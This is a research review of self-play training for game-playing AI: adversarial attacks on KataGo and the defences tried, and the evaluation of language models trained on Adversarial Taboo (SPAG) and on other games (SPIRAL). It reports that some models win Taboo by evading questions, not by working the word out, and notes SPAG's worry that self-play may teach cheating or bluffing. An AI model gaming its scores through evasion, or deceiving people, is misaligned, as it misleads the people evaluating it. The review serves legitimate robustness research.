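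Singh attributes the collapse to the two networks adapting ever more narrowly to each other, and calls the outcome a Nash equilibrium. It cannot have been one, because the game treats both sides alike and an equilibrium policy would therefore at least break even against any opponent, including a random one. Cycling or poor coverage could explain the collapse, since neither requires the players to be near equilibrium.

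In Singh's experiment, the two networks had different weights, so one could in principle have won more often than the other, which would have been some warning of a weakness. In SPIRAL and MARSHAL, the same weights play both seats, so the win rate cannot reveal a weakness even in this way.

As a remedy, Singh replaced the training partner with the random player in 20% of games. Networks from ten new runs won an average of 77.1% of their test games, ranging from 55.7% to 93.9%. This is a large improvement, but the random player was now a training partner as well as the test opponent, so the result does not show that the networks could play well against unfamiliar opponents. The remedy also failed in a further run, in which Singh kept the random opponents but stopped rescaling the numbers that describe the board. That network reached win rates of 97% to 100% against its partner but won only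 12.6% of its games against the random player. The original collapse and this second one each come from a single run of one game, so they show that such failures happen, but not how often.

### The attacks on KataGo

Singh's networks were weak players, so the Go studies tested whether better training would cure the problem, using KataGo, a program much stronger than any human. KataGo learns by self-play and chooses its moves by searching ahead, guided by a neural network. Wang and colleagues froze KataGo and trained an adversary to beat it. The adversary could place stones and pass like any other player. During training it could also query KataGo's network on any position and see the output, but it had no access to the weights. It started from random play and trained against successively stronger versions of KataGo.

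The first adversary was trained with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues patched this fault and repeated the attack. The new adversary, trained with 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. It won all 1,048 test games against the patched program, which also played without search.

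Searching further ahead helped KataGo, but the adversary still won most games. It won 95.7% of them when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best humans. When KataGo played without the patch and examined ten million positions per move, the adversary won 72% of 50 games. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before it lost the ring, often until one move before.

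Yet the adversary was a poor Go player. Human amateurs beat it, even though it beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals. Wang and colleagues mention earlier work arguing that such cycles become rarer as play in real games gets stronger, but they found one at the highest level of play. Timbers and colleagues similarly beat a private copy of AlphaZero, another self-play program, winning 90% of games when AlphaZero played without search and 65% when it examined 800 positions per move.

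The weakness was also not limited to one sequence of moves. A Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team studied the adversary's games, learned the method and won more than 90% of games against a strong KataGo player on a public server, with no computer assistance. Without retraining, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against the program Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but the adversary loses to amateurs, and a player that weak would normally win no games against these programs.

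### Attempts to defend KataGo

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions in which the ring trick was under way. By May 2023, a network trained this way needed only a little search to win all 50 test games against the original adversary. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against the same network, with a slightly different version of the trick, when that network searched 4,096 positions per move.

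Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later networks and tried two more. In one, they alternated attack and defence for nine rounds, with the defending network playing 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network, which combines information from small patches of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They trained this network by self-play as well.

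| Defence | Positions KataGo or its replacement examined per move | Win rate of an adversary trained against it |
|---|---|---|
| Patch against early passing only | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| Special starting positions, network of May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Special starting positions, network of December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Special starting positions, network of May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
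| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All these adversaries used some form of the ring trick. Tseng and colleagues found a different weakness in the December 2023 network. One adversary got it to give away two stones needlessly and won 91% of games when the network searched 512 positions per move, though the attack worked less well against deeper search.

The nine-round defence is the clearest example of how training against particular opponents can leave a network vulnerable to new ones. Given a modest amount of search, the defending network usually beat the adversary it had just trained against and all the earlier ones. A fresh adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defender's compute, then won 81% of games when the defender searched 512 positions per move. To a human, the new rings looked much like the old ones and were no harder to defend against, but the network had not learned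 to defend against rings in general. The defence did have some value, because the same adversary won only 4% of games when the defender searched 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng and colleagues suggest self-play as a likely cause, since every program known to have the weakness learned that way and changing the type of network did not remove it. Playing only against an equally strong opponent that chooses moves in the same way may discourage exploration. The case for self-play is an inference by elimination, and they acknowledge that deep learning in general could be the cause. Neither Go study trained a comparable program by another method, which would be needed to separate the two explanations.

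Later work has reduced the problem but not solved it. *ResTNet* (2024) combines KataGo's kind of network with transformer layers and substantially lowers the ring adversary's average success rate from 70.44%. However, resisting an existing adversary is easier than resisting a new one, as the nine-round defence shows. At the end of 2025, *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* still listed KataGo's exploitability among the imperfections of this type of training.

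### Where plain self-play does well

Adding other opponents does not always help. Patwa (2026), in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, compared three ways of choosing training opponents in a card game where four players race to get rid of their cards. Patwa gave each player the same amount of training, then tested it against three copies of Smart, a hand-written program. A player as good as Smart would win 25% of these games. The player trained only against its current self won 43.5%, the one trained against its own earlier versions won 40.6%, and the one trained only against Smart won 37.8%.

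Patwa's explanation is that old versions make mistakes the learner can already punish, so games against them waste some of its limited training. With longer training, the variety of opponents might be more useful. Each figure comes from 1,000 games by a single trained player, and the gap of 2.9 percentage points between training against current and earlier versions could easily be chance. Training against the current version also came first with a second learning method, which makes the result more credible. With four players, though, an equilibrium policy lacks the guarantee it has with two, and none of the test opponents searched for weaknesses.

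Stronger evidence comes from Generals.io, an online war game in which two players expand across a grid and try to capture each other's base, mostly without seeing what the other is doing. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program for seven days on four graphics processors. It played only against its current self and was rewarded only for winning or losing. Over two months on the public ranking, it came first in all ten weekly standings and won 82.5% of 1,147 rated games. It beat the two top-rated humans 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18.

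A human who plays 256 games against a program that never changes has time to look for a repeatable trick. If the strongest opponent found one, it was not enough to win the series. This is much better evidence of robustness than a win rate against a fixed program. But Straka and colleagues did not train an adversary or measure exploitability, and human play can miss a weakness. KataGo had been in public use since 2019, with professionals among its users, before the attacks of 2022 exposed the ring trick.

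Straka and colleagues also released a running average of the weights over roughly the last thousand updates instead of the latest weights, partly in the hope of keeping skills against opponents that the current version no longer met. After the early stage of training, the averaged player was stronger than the latest one at every comparison, by an average of 65 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 59% of games. The guarantee of fictitious play does not carry over, because it applies to averaging policies rather than weights, but the gain fits the idea that the latest version loses some earlier skills.

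Rudolph and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for self-play, because they measured exploitability exactly. They compared three ordinary policy-gradient methods in self-play with four more specialized methods, across 7,000 training runs on five games with hidden information, including Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and a version of Liar's Dice. One of the specialized methods was based on fictitious play, and another, from Lanctot and colleagues, builds a pool of best responses. None of the four outperformed the ordinary methods. The pool-based method did especially badly. In four of the games, at least half of the settings tried for it produced players with exploitability above 0.98, where 1 is the worst possible.

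Ordinary self-play tends to cycle, and much of the reason it can still do so well seems to be a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its choices. In rock-paper-scissors, the bonus makes a policy that would otherwise circle endlessly spiral in to the equilibrium, because the equilibrium is to choose the three moves equally often. In other games, it draws the policy towards a somewhat more random version of an equilibrium. Rudolph and colleagues got the lowest average exploitability with bonus weights between 0.05 and 0.2, whereas widely used software defaults to between 0 and 0.01. Earlier researchers may therefore have judged self-play by runs with too small a bonus.

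Rudolph and colleagues caution that four of the five games are much alike, that they tested only one version of each specialized method, and that all the methods were probably still improving when training stopped. The good players also remained exploitable. In a check of one of the policy-gradient methods, the trained player had an exploitability of about 0.14 in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and 0.20 in a version of Hex with hidden moves. These players also chose from short lists of legal moves and trained for ten million steps, so they could explore a much larger share of their game than a language model can explore of a conversation.

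## Adversarial Taboo against unfamiliar opponents

In Adversarial Taboo, an attacker can approach the target word in many more ways than two copies of one model are likely to try on each other. This variety matters only if a defender that copes with one approach can fail against another. That happened in the earliest experiments with the game, several years before self-play with large language models.

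### The same defender against two ways of hinting

Yao and colleagues built their players from the language software of the time. In the simpler of their two setups, the attacker turned sentences from Wikipedia into questions, and the defender looked up the answers in Wikipedia. They improved the attacker and defender in turn. Each pairing played five games of up to ten turns for each of 563 target words.

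At first the attacker asked directly about the target word and the defender answered, so the defender nearly always lost. Yao and colleagues then had the defender announce an answer as its guess whenever it was confident enough. To counter this, they had the attacker use a database of everyday associations to find things related to the target word and ask about those. Finally, they had the defender hold back its best answer, give its second-best one when that was good enough, and work out the target word from the answers it had held back over several turns.

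| Attacker | Defender | Attacker won | Defender won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks directly | Answers every question | 99.5% | – | 0.5% |
| Asks directly | Guesses when confident | 39.7% | 59.9% | 0.4% |
| Asks about related things | Guesses when confident | 70.8% | 26.1% | 3.1% |
| Asks about related things | Holds back its best answers | 55.7% | 28.5% | 15.8% |

The second and third rows have the same defender, which won 59.9% of games against direct questions but only 26.1% against indirect ones. The win rate of a defender built on a different question-answering program dropped from 55.4% to 25.9%. Neither defender had learned its guessing rule by playing against direct questions, so they had not adapted too closely to a training partner. The results show that a defender's win rate can depend heavily on the attack style, so it is hard to predict from a test with one style how a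 defender will do against others.

In the second set-up, the defenders were chatbots and the attacker chose its messages from the discussion site Reddit. A classifier predicted which message was most likely to make the defender say the target word. When Yao and colleagues trained the classifier on replies that people had written on Reddit, the attacker won about 30% of games against each of two chatbots. After they retrained it on replies from the chatbot it was about to face, the attacker's win rate rose to 50.9% against ConceptFlow but fell to 16.3% against DialoGPT. They attribute the fall to DialoGPT's more varied replies, which are harder to predict. An attacker trained on one defender's replies is a simple exploiter, and the SPAG project never tested its models against one.

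### How SPAG trains its players

Cheng and colleagues replaced these specialized programs with two general language models, LLaMA-2-7B from Meta and Baichuan-2-13B from the Chinese company Baichuan. They took target words from the 50,000 most frequent words in a large collection of American English, leaving out words with little meaning of their own, such as "the".

The model first learned to imitate the winners of games that GPT-4 played against itself. GPT-4 played one game for each of the 30,000 most frequent words, with a turn limit chosen at random between three and eight. Three rounds of self-play followed. In each round, the model trained on games played by a frozen copy of itself. These games covered the full word list and lasted at most five turns.

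Self-play training minimizes the following quantity, where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of games the attacker won and $\mathcal{D}$ the set the defender won:

$$-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{A}}\Big[\sum_t \rho_t a_t-\beta K\Big]-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\sum_t \rho_t a_t-\beta K\Big]-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

In both sums, $\rho_t$ is the probability that the new model gives the winner's utterance at turn $t$, divided by the probability that the frozen copy gave it. The number $a_t$ is that utterance's share of the reward. A win is worth one point, which Cheng and colleagues divide among the winner's utterances so that each counts 0.8 times as much as the next. The last utterance therefore gets 0.56 of the point in a two-turn game and 0.30 in a five-turn game.

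The term $K$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the frozen copy. It is a penalty with weight $\beta=0.2$ that keeps each round's changes small. The final term, with weight $\alpha=0.5$, is supervised fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 general instructions with answers written by GPT-3. It is meant to preserve the model's general language ability.

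Both safeguards may also affect how the model plays. The penalty keeps it fairly close to the style it copied from GPT-4, although changes can add up over three rounds because each round compares the model with a new frozen copy. The Alpaca data trains the model to answer questions directly, and defenders often lose by doing so.

An ordinary policy gradient would also make the loser's utterances less likely. Cheng and colleagues left those utterances out because training on them was unstable and damaged the models' general use of language. Leaving them out weakens the defender's training. When an attack succeeds, training makes that attack more likely in future, but the defender's losing reply has no direct effect. The defender learns only from games it won by guessing the word.

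If a defender survives an attack one time in ten and then guesses the word, training makes its successful replies more likely. But if the attack works every time, the defender learns nothing from it, while the attacker learns to use it more often. Ties have no effect on training either, so a defender is never rewarded just for avoiding the word.

### What the game tests measured

Cheng and colleagues tested their models with 168 words for everyday objects, which other researchers had compiled for the game 20 Questions. For each word, the models played GPT-4 twice, once in each role. A tie counted as half a win. The average win rate rose with each round of self-play, as did the models' scores on reasoning benchmarks.

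GPT-4 did not learn from these games, so the rising win rate is better evidence of progress than self-play results would be. But each model played at most 336 games, so a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about five percentage points.

The models had probably trained on most of the test words. Cheng and colleagues do not mention removing them from the training list, and a list of the 50,000 most frequent English words would include the names of most everyday objects. If the test words were left in, the models played a game with most of them in every round of self-play.

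GPT-4 was also a familiar opponent. In the imitation stage, the models learned to attack and defend by copying play that had beaten GPT-4 in the opposite role. They had never played GPT-4 directly, but they had trained on thousands of its games, so it was not a held-out opponent by the definition used here.

The sample games also suggest that the attackers all played in much the same way. Cheng and colleagues print ten games, two played by GPT-4 and eight by LLaMA-2-7B at different stages of training. In all ten, every turn by the attacker ends with a question. Many of the questions describe something and ask for its name. For example, an attacker whose word was "arbitration" asked the defender to name a formal process in which a neutral third party makes a binding decision. Ten selected games are a small sample, but one would expect this similarity when every attacker is GPT-4 or a model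 trained to imitate it.

In a second test, Cheng and colleagues matched attackers and defenders from different stages of training and found that defenders from later rounds did better. Those defenders had already trained against most of the attackers they faced.

| Defender | Attackers in the games it learned from |
|---|---|
| After imitation | GPT-4 |
| After round 1 | GPT-4, imitation model |
| After round 2 | GPT-4, imitation model, round-1 model |
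| After round 3 | GPT-4, imitation model, round-1 model, round-2 model |

The defender from round 3 had trained on games played by every attacker except the one from its own round, which has the same weights as the defender. Later defenders may have become better at the game in general, or they may have learned how this one family of attackers gives hints. Only games against an attacker from outside the family could distinguish these explanations.

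The win rates leave out games with broken rules, so some failures may also be missing from them. Cheng and colleagues do not report how many such games there were. For example, an attacker that says the target word breaks the rules, so its mistake may not have counted against it. An unfamiliar opponent could well cause more mistakes of this kind by drawing a model into a conversation unlike those it trained on.

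The word-matching software also produces some odd results. In one sample game, the target was "vaccine" and the defender said "vaccination" in its first reply. The software did not count this as a form of the target word, so the game continued, and the defender won by guessing "vaccine" on its next turn. A human judge might well have given the game to the attacker.

During training, games took fewer turns and the players' utterances became shorter. Cheng and colleagues present this as both players learning to win with less communication. But they note in an appendix that their reward rule encourages short games, so the trend would be expected even without better play. The trend could also mean that the two copies had learned to recognize each other's cues. Shorter games also give a defender less practice against an attacker that approaches the word slowly.

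### An invented example of a defender that fails

A defender trained on one kind of hint could fail against others. As an invented example, suppose the target word is "bridge" and the defender has mostly seen quiz questions. It has learned to guess whenever a question describes something and asks for its name.

The first attacker asks, "What do we call a structure that carries a road across a river?" The defender recognizes the pattern, guesses "bridge" and wins.

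The second attacker says that its brother has just come back from San Francisco and talks of nothing but walking across the bay in the fog. This gives the defender no description to match and no question to answer, so it makes conversation. It loses by replying that the Golden Gate Bridge must look wonderful in that weather.

The third attacker asks, "What do we call a boat that carries cars across a river?" This is another quiz question, so the defender confidently guesses "ferry" and loses. The trick exploits the habit that let the defender beat the first attacker, so a defender that has become quicker to answer quiz questions would be easier to fool.

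An attacker could in principle discover the ferry trick through self-play, which rewards it whenever the defender guesses wrong. But an attacker that imitates GPT-4 may rarely try it. Even if the attacker tried it often, the defender would learn to resist it only from games in which it avoided the bait and later guessed "bridge". Nobody has tested whether SPAG's defenders would fall for either trick.

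Misleading the other player is part of the attacker's job, but Cheng and colleagues worry that the models may also have learned cheating, bluffing or other unsafe tricks. They write that they have not studied the possible harms enough, and they urge developers to check models trained by self-play as exhaustively as possible. Win rates can't reveal such tricks because they measure only how often a model wins.

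### Later games with hidden words

*Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026), the closest successor to SPAG, also uses Adversarial Taboo for training. It trains two newer models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-14B, first on 32,000 example games and then through self-play. Of the example games, 23,000 are SPAG's GPT-4 games and the rest come from GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2.

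Ordinary self-play improves one player's moves as if the other player's policy would stay the same. Wang and colleagues add a term that estimates how the other player's next update would respond, and favours changes that would still help after that update. This could reduce the cycling that occurs when each player only reacts to the other. However, the term assumes that the opponent is a copy of the model and learns by the same rule, whereas a person learns differently and an attacker with fixed weights does not learn at all.

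To test the method, the researchers matched models trained in different ways against one another in 1,000 games. Those trained with the extra term won clearly more often. This test is broader than SPAG's because the opponents were trained by different methods. But all the models had learned the game from the same 32,000 examples, so they may still have shared a style of attack.

The study also tested OpenAI's reasoning model o3 without training it on the game. o3 did fairly well as a defender because it was good at working out the word from clues, but it struggled as an attacker. An average over both roles, such as SPAG's result against GPT-4, can hide this kind of difference.

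*Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (2025) used SPAG's training method as a baseline in six games, with four test opponents. Models trained with SPAG's method had an average win rate of 41.7%, slightly below the 43.5% for models trained only by imitation. The study's own self-play method reached 50.1%. The comparison comes from researchers promoting a rival method and doesn't include Taboo, but it suggests that SPAG's way of dividing up the reward may not suit every game, as the study itself argues.

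Other projects use the party game Who Is the Spy, in which every player except the spy is given some information. In *Vision-Zero* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), models that can process images play it against themselves. Four players see a picture and the spy sees a blank one. All five give clues about the picture, and the four then vote on who the spy is. The spy has to use the others' clues to work out what the picture shows, much as a defender in Taboo has to work out the target word.

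The version based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B raised its win rate from 50% to 71% during training. This is a clear improvement over 100 games, but the opponent was the model's own untrained original. When the researchers trained only the clue-giving, progress stopped early. They explain that the reward for a clue depends on votes from the same model, and a poor voter cannot tell a good clue from a bad one. Training the voting as well, with the spy's true identity as the correct answer, kept the model improving. The dependence on the model's own votes also limits what a high win rate in self-play can mean, because a spy that has learned to fool copies of itself may not fool a better voter.

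*GIFT* (2026) trains on a word-based version of the same game. It uses Qwen3-14B as a fixed set of opponents instead of self-play, and switches between four wordings of the rules so that the trained model depends less on any one wording. *Playpen* (2025) includes ordinary Taboo, in which the player who knows the word wants the other to guess it. Since both players win or lose together, the guesser never has to deal with misleading clues.

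### Games against people

People have played both roles in Adversarial Taboo, but only against systems that had not trained on the game by self-play. In Yao and colleagues' experiment, native English speakers defended against a program that picked Reddit messages likely to make them say the target word. In 50 games where the defenders did not know they were playing, the attacker won 60%. In another 50, where they knew the rules, the attacker won 46%, the defenders won 10% and the rest were ties. Even people who know the rules often say the word, so a trained model that sometimes says it may still be a good defender.

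*GameArena* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2024), a different benchmark from the 2026 *Game Arena*, reversed the roles. Paid volunteers attacked five leading models of the time in a game with nearly the same rules. They had five turns, of at most 140 characters each, to make the model say the word. The models won between 61% and 67% of games. Some models' results varied a good deal with the wording of their instructions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for instance, averaged 61% over five versions, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points.

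The models sometimes won without working out the word. Hu and colleagues later took each model back through its games and asked it after every turn to list the words it considered possible. GPT-4o had the highest win rate, 67%, but only 56% of its lists included the right word. Claude 3.5 Sonnet won less often, yet 69% of its lists included the right word. Mistral Large often failed to guess at all in the benchmark's games. It won 66% of its Taboo matches but almost none in the other two games, which require the model to commit to an answer.

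Hu and colleagues explain that a model can win at Taboo by refusing to answer questions. Under SPAG's rules, a defender that never says or guesses the target word only ties. But a tie counts as half a win, so a defender that dodged every question would still have a win rate of 50%. Asking a trained defender to list the possible target words would help show whether it had become better at detecting the attacker's aim or merely more evasive.

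Clues from people may also be harder for models to interpret. In *Don't Say It!* (2026), people and two openly available models played ordinary Taboo in Italian, each group guessing from descriptions the other wrote. The models were much worse at guessing than the people. Neither model had trained by self-play, and the language and rules differ from SPAG's. But a defender in Adversarial Taboo also has to guess a word from someone else's clues, and SPAG's defenders practised only on clues from GPT-4 and copies of themselves.

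No published study appears to have tested a model trained by self-play on Adversarial Taboo against human players, or to have trained a new attacker to beat such a model. Both tests are feasible. Hu and colleagues collected more than 2,000 games of three kinds in ten weeks, and researchers could train an attacker against a SPAG defender, as the Go researchers did against KataGo.

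## Self-play compared with training against a fixed opponent

SPAG tested its models against GPT-4, whose games they had learned from, and against other models from the same training run. In SPIRAL, Liu and colleagues compared self-play directly with training against fixed opponents. They also tested their models in games and against an opponent that the self-play training had not included.

### How SPIRAL trains its models

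Liu and colleagues applied the method to four models from the Qwen and Llama families. The game results discussed here come from Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. They trained some copies, which they call specialists, on a single game each, and a multi-game model on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and Simple Negotiation together.

At each of the 400 training steps, the same weights play both sides and the model trains on 128 new turns, for a total of 51,200. Given the reported game lengths, this is probably fewer than 10,000 complete games, compared with roughly 150,000 in SPAG. One run takes about 25 hours on eight H100 GPUs.

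Unlike SPAG, SPIRAL also learns from the loser's replies, by making them less likely. It has no penalty for drifting from the starting model, and it gives every move in a game the same credit, whereas SPAG gives more to later moves.

### A separate average for each seat

As the baseline for each update, Liu and colleagues keep a running average of the reward for each game $G$ and each seat $p$, a method they call role-conditioned advantage estimation. After a game in which seat $p$ earns $R_p$, the software computes

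$$b_{G,p}\leftarrow\alpha\,b_{G,p}+(1-\alpha)R_p,\qquad A_{G,p}=R_p-b_{G,p}.$$

The average $b_{G,p}$ starts at zero, and $\alpha$ is 0.95. The advantage $A_{G,p}$ determines how much the update raises or lowers the probability of everything the model wrote from that seat.

Suppose that the running average at tic-tac-toe has reached 0.30 for the first player and −0.30 for the second. The next game could then have these effects:

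| Result | First player's new average | First player's advantage | Second player's new average | Second player's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First player wins | 0.335 | +0.665 | −0.335 | −0.665 |
| Draw | 0.285 | −0.285 | −0.285 | +0.285 |
| Second player wins | 0.235 | −1.235 | −0.235 | +1.235 |

A win for the second player changes the weights almost twice as much as a win for the first, because it is less expected. A game's influence on the average halves after about 14 more games of the same kind, so the average can keep up with a model that is changing fast.

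A single average reward for both seats would not help, because the two rewards in a zero-sum game always add up to zero and so the average would stay at zero. Training would then tend to make replies from the stronger seat more likely and replies from the weaker seat less likely, regardless of their quality. These effects cancel out over many games, but they add a lot of noise within a batch of 128 turns.

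When Liu and colleagues left out the separate averages, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 3,500 characters to almost none, until a typical reply was an empty space for reasoning followed by the word "bet". Liu and colleagues variously date the start of this collapse to about 100, 150 or 200 steps. The updates also shrank to almost nothing, as one would expect if the model had begun to give nearly the same reply every time, since training works by comparing different replies.

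Liu and colleagues think the noise pushes the model back and forth between extreme strategies until it settles on very short answers. They also write that the model learned to play the game even as it stopped reasoning. A researcher who watched only win rates might therefore miss the collapse.

The separate averages work less well when there are many games. Li, Zhang and colleagues (*GameSmith*, 2026) had a language model write new zero-sum games and expanded them into 336 variants. A training run visits most variants only a few times, so each average is based on little data. For example, if a seat's true average is 0.30, the running average typically reaches only 0.07 after five games.

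In runs by Li and colleagues, reasoning scores under role-conditioned advantage estimation peaked early, usually within 40 steps, and then stayed well below their starting level for most of training. The researchers got better scores on all four models they tried by combining the average of the current batch with a prediction based on each game's rules and size. These scores come from reasoning benchmarks, so they are better evidence about the stability of training than about strength of play.

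### The claim that self-play prevents overfitting

The argument for self-play is that a fixed opponent always has the same faults, so a model that has found a way to exploit them gains little by learning anything else. In self-play the opponent is a copy of the model and learns too, so a trick stops working once the copy has learned to answer it. Liu and colleagues write that this pressure forces models to develop "robust strategies that cannot be easily exploited", and add on their project page that only robust and generalizable ways of reasoning survive the competition.

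One experiment compared four ways of training the same model on Kuhn poker, each for 400 steps with the same settings. In one, the model played itself. In the other three, its fixed opponent was Mistral-Small-3, Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, or a program that chose legal moves at random.

The version trained against the random program failed completely, mainly because of illegal replies rather than poor strategy. The untrained model often gave illegal replies, and the random program never did. To win, the model had to reply legally on every turn, so it hardly ever earned a reward to learn from. If it replied legally 40% of the time, for example, it would get through five turns in a row only 1% of the time.

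Mistral and Gemini also sometimes made illegal moves, which gave the learner some wins. Self-play nearly eliminates the shortage of wins, because when one copy makes an illegal move, the other wins. A model that could already follow the format might have learned well from the random program. SPAG teaches that ability in an imitation stage, which SPIRAL lacks.

The comparison with Gemini says more about play:

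| Training step | Model trained against Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite: win rate against Gemini | Self-play model: win rate against its own version from 16 steps earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.0% | 52.3% |
| 128 | 37.5% | 51.7% |
| 384 | 62.5% | 50.9% |

Liu and colleagues interpret the rise to 62.5% as the model gradually exploiting Gemini's fixed habits. The model may instead have learned sound poker, which would also beat Gemini. Only games against other opponents could distinguish these explanations. The figure is also uncertain, because all the percentages in that column are multiples of 12.5%, which suggests that they come from very few games. If there were 16, 62.5% means ten wins, and a player with an even chance in each game would win ten or more about 23% of the time.

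Their main evidence for overfitting is that the Gemini-trained model scored 5 points lower than the self-play model in mathematics and 3 points lower in general reasoning, but these scores do not measure poker skill. They also report that the self-play model performed better than the Mistral-trained and Gemini-trained models on average across several games. This result favours self-play, especially as the Gemini-trained model had practised against a model closely related to the test opponent. But most of the games were new to all the models, so the average combines poker skill with the ability to learn a new game and make legal moves.

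The self-play column shows only that the opponents were well matched. A version from 16 steps earlier is almost the same model, and a model that plays itself averages 50% however well it plays. A small edge over a recent version could come from steady progress or from cycling.

A model that wins 51.7% of games against its version from 16 steps earlier leads it by about 12 Elo points. There are 24 such intervals between step 16 and step 400, so if every gain also held against all earlier versions, the final model would be about 280 points stronger than the model at step 16 and would beat it in roughly 84% of games. If the model was cycling, the final version might be no better than the early one, even though it had beaten its recent versions throughout the run. Telling these cases apart requires matches between distant versions, because matches between versions 16 steps apart would look the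 same in both.

### Results against Gemini-2.0-Flash

To test their models against an outside opponent, Liu and colleagues had them play Gemini-2.0-Flash, a general-purpose Google model that newer models have long surpassed. Each win rate comes from 512 games with the starting player chosen at random. They gave the same test to an ordinary instruction-tuned model and a program that moves at random.

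| Player | Tic-tac-toe | Kuhn poker | Simple Negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 24.5% | 31.3% | 8.2% |
| Base model before self-play | 17.5% | 21.5% | 15.6% |
| Tic-tac-toe specialist | 56.6% | 24.4% | 30.5% |
| Kuhn poker specialist | 31.0% | 48.5% | 28.7% |
| Negotiation specialist | 27.7% | 16.8% | 39.1% |
| Multi-game model | 54.3% | 53.9% | 33.2% |
| Instruction-tuned model | 52.7% | 48.5% | 46.2% |

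Self-play raised the base model's win rate at tic-tac-toe and poker by more than 30 percentage points. None of the self-play models had trained on Gemini's games, yet the gains carried over to Gemini as an opponent, which is better evidence than SPAG has.

The multi-game model compares less favorably with the instruction-tuned model. It was 1.6 points ahead at tic-tac-toe and 5.4 points ahead at poker, but with 512 games per player, a difference of less than about six points could be chance. Self-play had brought a model that could barely play up to about the level of ordinary instruction tuning in those two games, but at negotiation it was still 13 points behind.

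Gemini-2.0-Flash was also a weak opponent, at least at tic-tac-toe. A perfect tic-tac-toe player never loses, but Gemini lost almost a quarter of its games to a program that moved at random, so it must have made serious mistakes or illegal moves in those games. A player that wins 54% of its games against Gemini may still be far from perfect, because a weak opponent rarely exposes a player's mistakes by punishing them.

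Liu and colleagues chose a checkpoint from each training run partly by its win rate against Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, a smaller relative of the test opponent, which may have raised the results slightly. An earlier version of the paper labels these results as games against Flash-Lite. An appendix gives different win rates against Gemini that don't match the main results and, judging by their values, appear to come from only about 16 games each.

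### What a win at Kuhn poker means

These percentages can't be compared with the game value of −1/18 of a chip per hand, because a win in this test is probably a win in a match of several hands. *MEMO* (2026), a project on improving models' play through their prompts, includes a Kuhn poker prompt for a three-hand match, which the player with the most chips at the end wins. SPIRAL's games seem to work the same way, although the number of hands may differ.

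Good play in a match differs from good play in a single hand. A player with a net gain of two chips before the last hand can fold to any bet, losing one chip, and still win the match. The equilibrium policy for a single hand sometimes calls a bet with a Queen, but calling here would only put the win at risk. Measuring SPIRAL's exploitability would therefore require analysing the whole match, including how the model's play depends on the score and the cards it has seen.

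The model can also draw the wrong conclusions from earlier rounds of a match. Liu and colleagues present one sample as an example of the model recognizing patterns. The model holds a Jack and notes that its opponent held the King in both previous rounds. It concludes that a bet might exploit the opponent's habit of calling aggressively. But a bet with a Jack wins only if the opponent folds, so it is the wrong move against someone who calls too often. The previous Kings also don't help predict the opponent's next card, because every round has a new deal. One sample can't show how common such errors are, but an opponent could easily induce this one by calling a few bets early in a match.

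### How much of the gain is learning to move legally

Invalid moves are the most likely reason the base model did worse than random play at tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker. Liu and colleagues recorded how often models made such moves during training but did not publish the rates.

Without the rates of illegal replies, the win rates don't show how much of the improvement came from replying legally and how much from better strategy. Suppose the base model spoiled 60% of its tic-tac-toe games with an illegal reply and won 44% of the rest. Its overall win rate would be about 17.5%, as observed. Learning to reply legally, with no improvement in strategy, would raise it to 44%, which is more than two thirds of the multi-game model's gain. If the base model instead spoiled 30% of its games and won 25% of the rest, its win rate would still be 17.5%, but legal replies would account for only about a fifth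 of the gain.

The specialists' results in games they had not practised suggest that much of their improvement came from learning to make legal moves. The poker specialist raised its win rate at tic-tac-toe from 17.5% to 31.0% without playing the game in training. Poker teaches a model to read a game prompt and answer in the required form, even though it teaches nothing about lines of three. Better general reasoning could also explain the rise. The benefit was limited, as the tic-tac-toe specialist won only 24.4% of its poker games, which is still below the win rate of random play.

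In a separate experiment, reported in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) used reinforcement learning to train small language models on tic-tac-toe, rewarding them for choosing moves that a full search had identified as best. In full games, the untrained model forfeited 121 of 160, while the trained model forfeited none of 154. Eliminating that many forfeits would greatly raise a model's win rate even if its strategy had barely improved.

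The models learned more than how to give legal replies. When Nagar and Tan forced untrained models to answer in the required format, those models chose a best move at most 8% of the time, compared with 27% to 76% for trained models. But the trained models' skill was fragile. The best of them fell from 73% to 44% when the board appeared as a grid of characters instead of a description in words. It also chose matching moves on rotated or mirrored boards, which are strategically equivalent, only about 57% of the time. These models did not learn by self-play and were smaller than SPIRAL's, but the results are a reason to test a trained player with more than one form of prompt.

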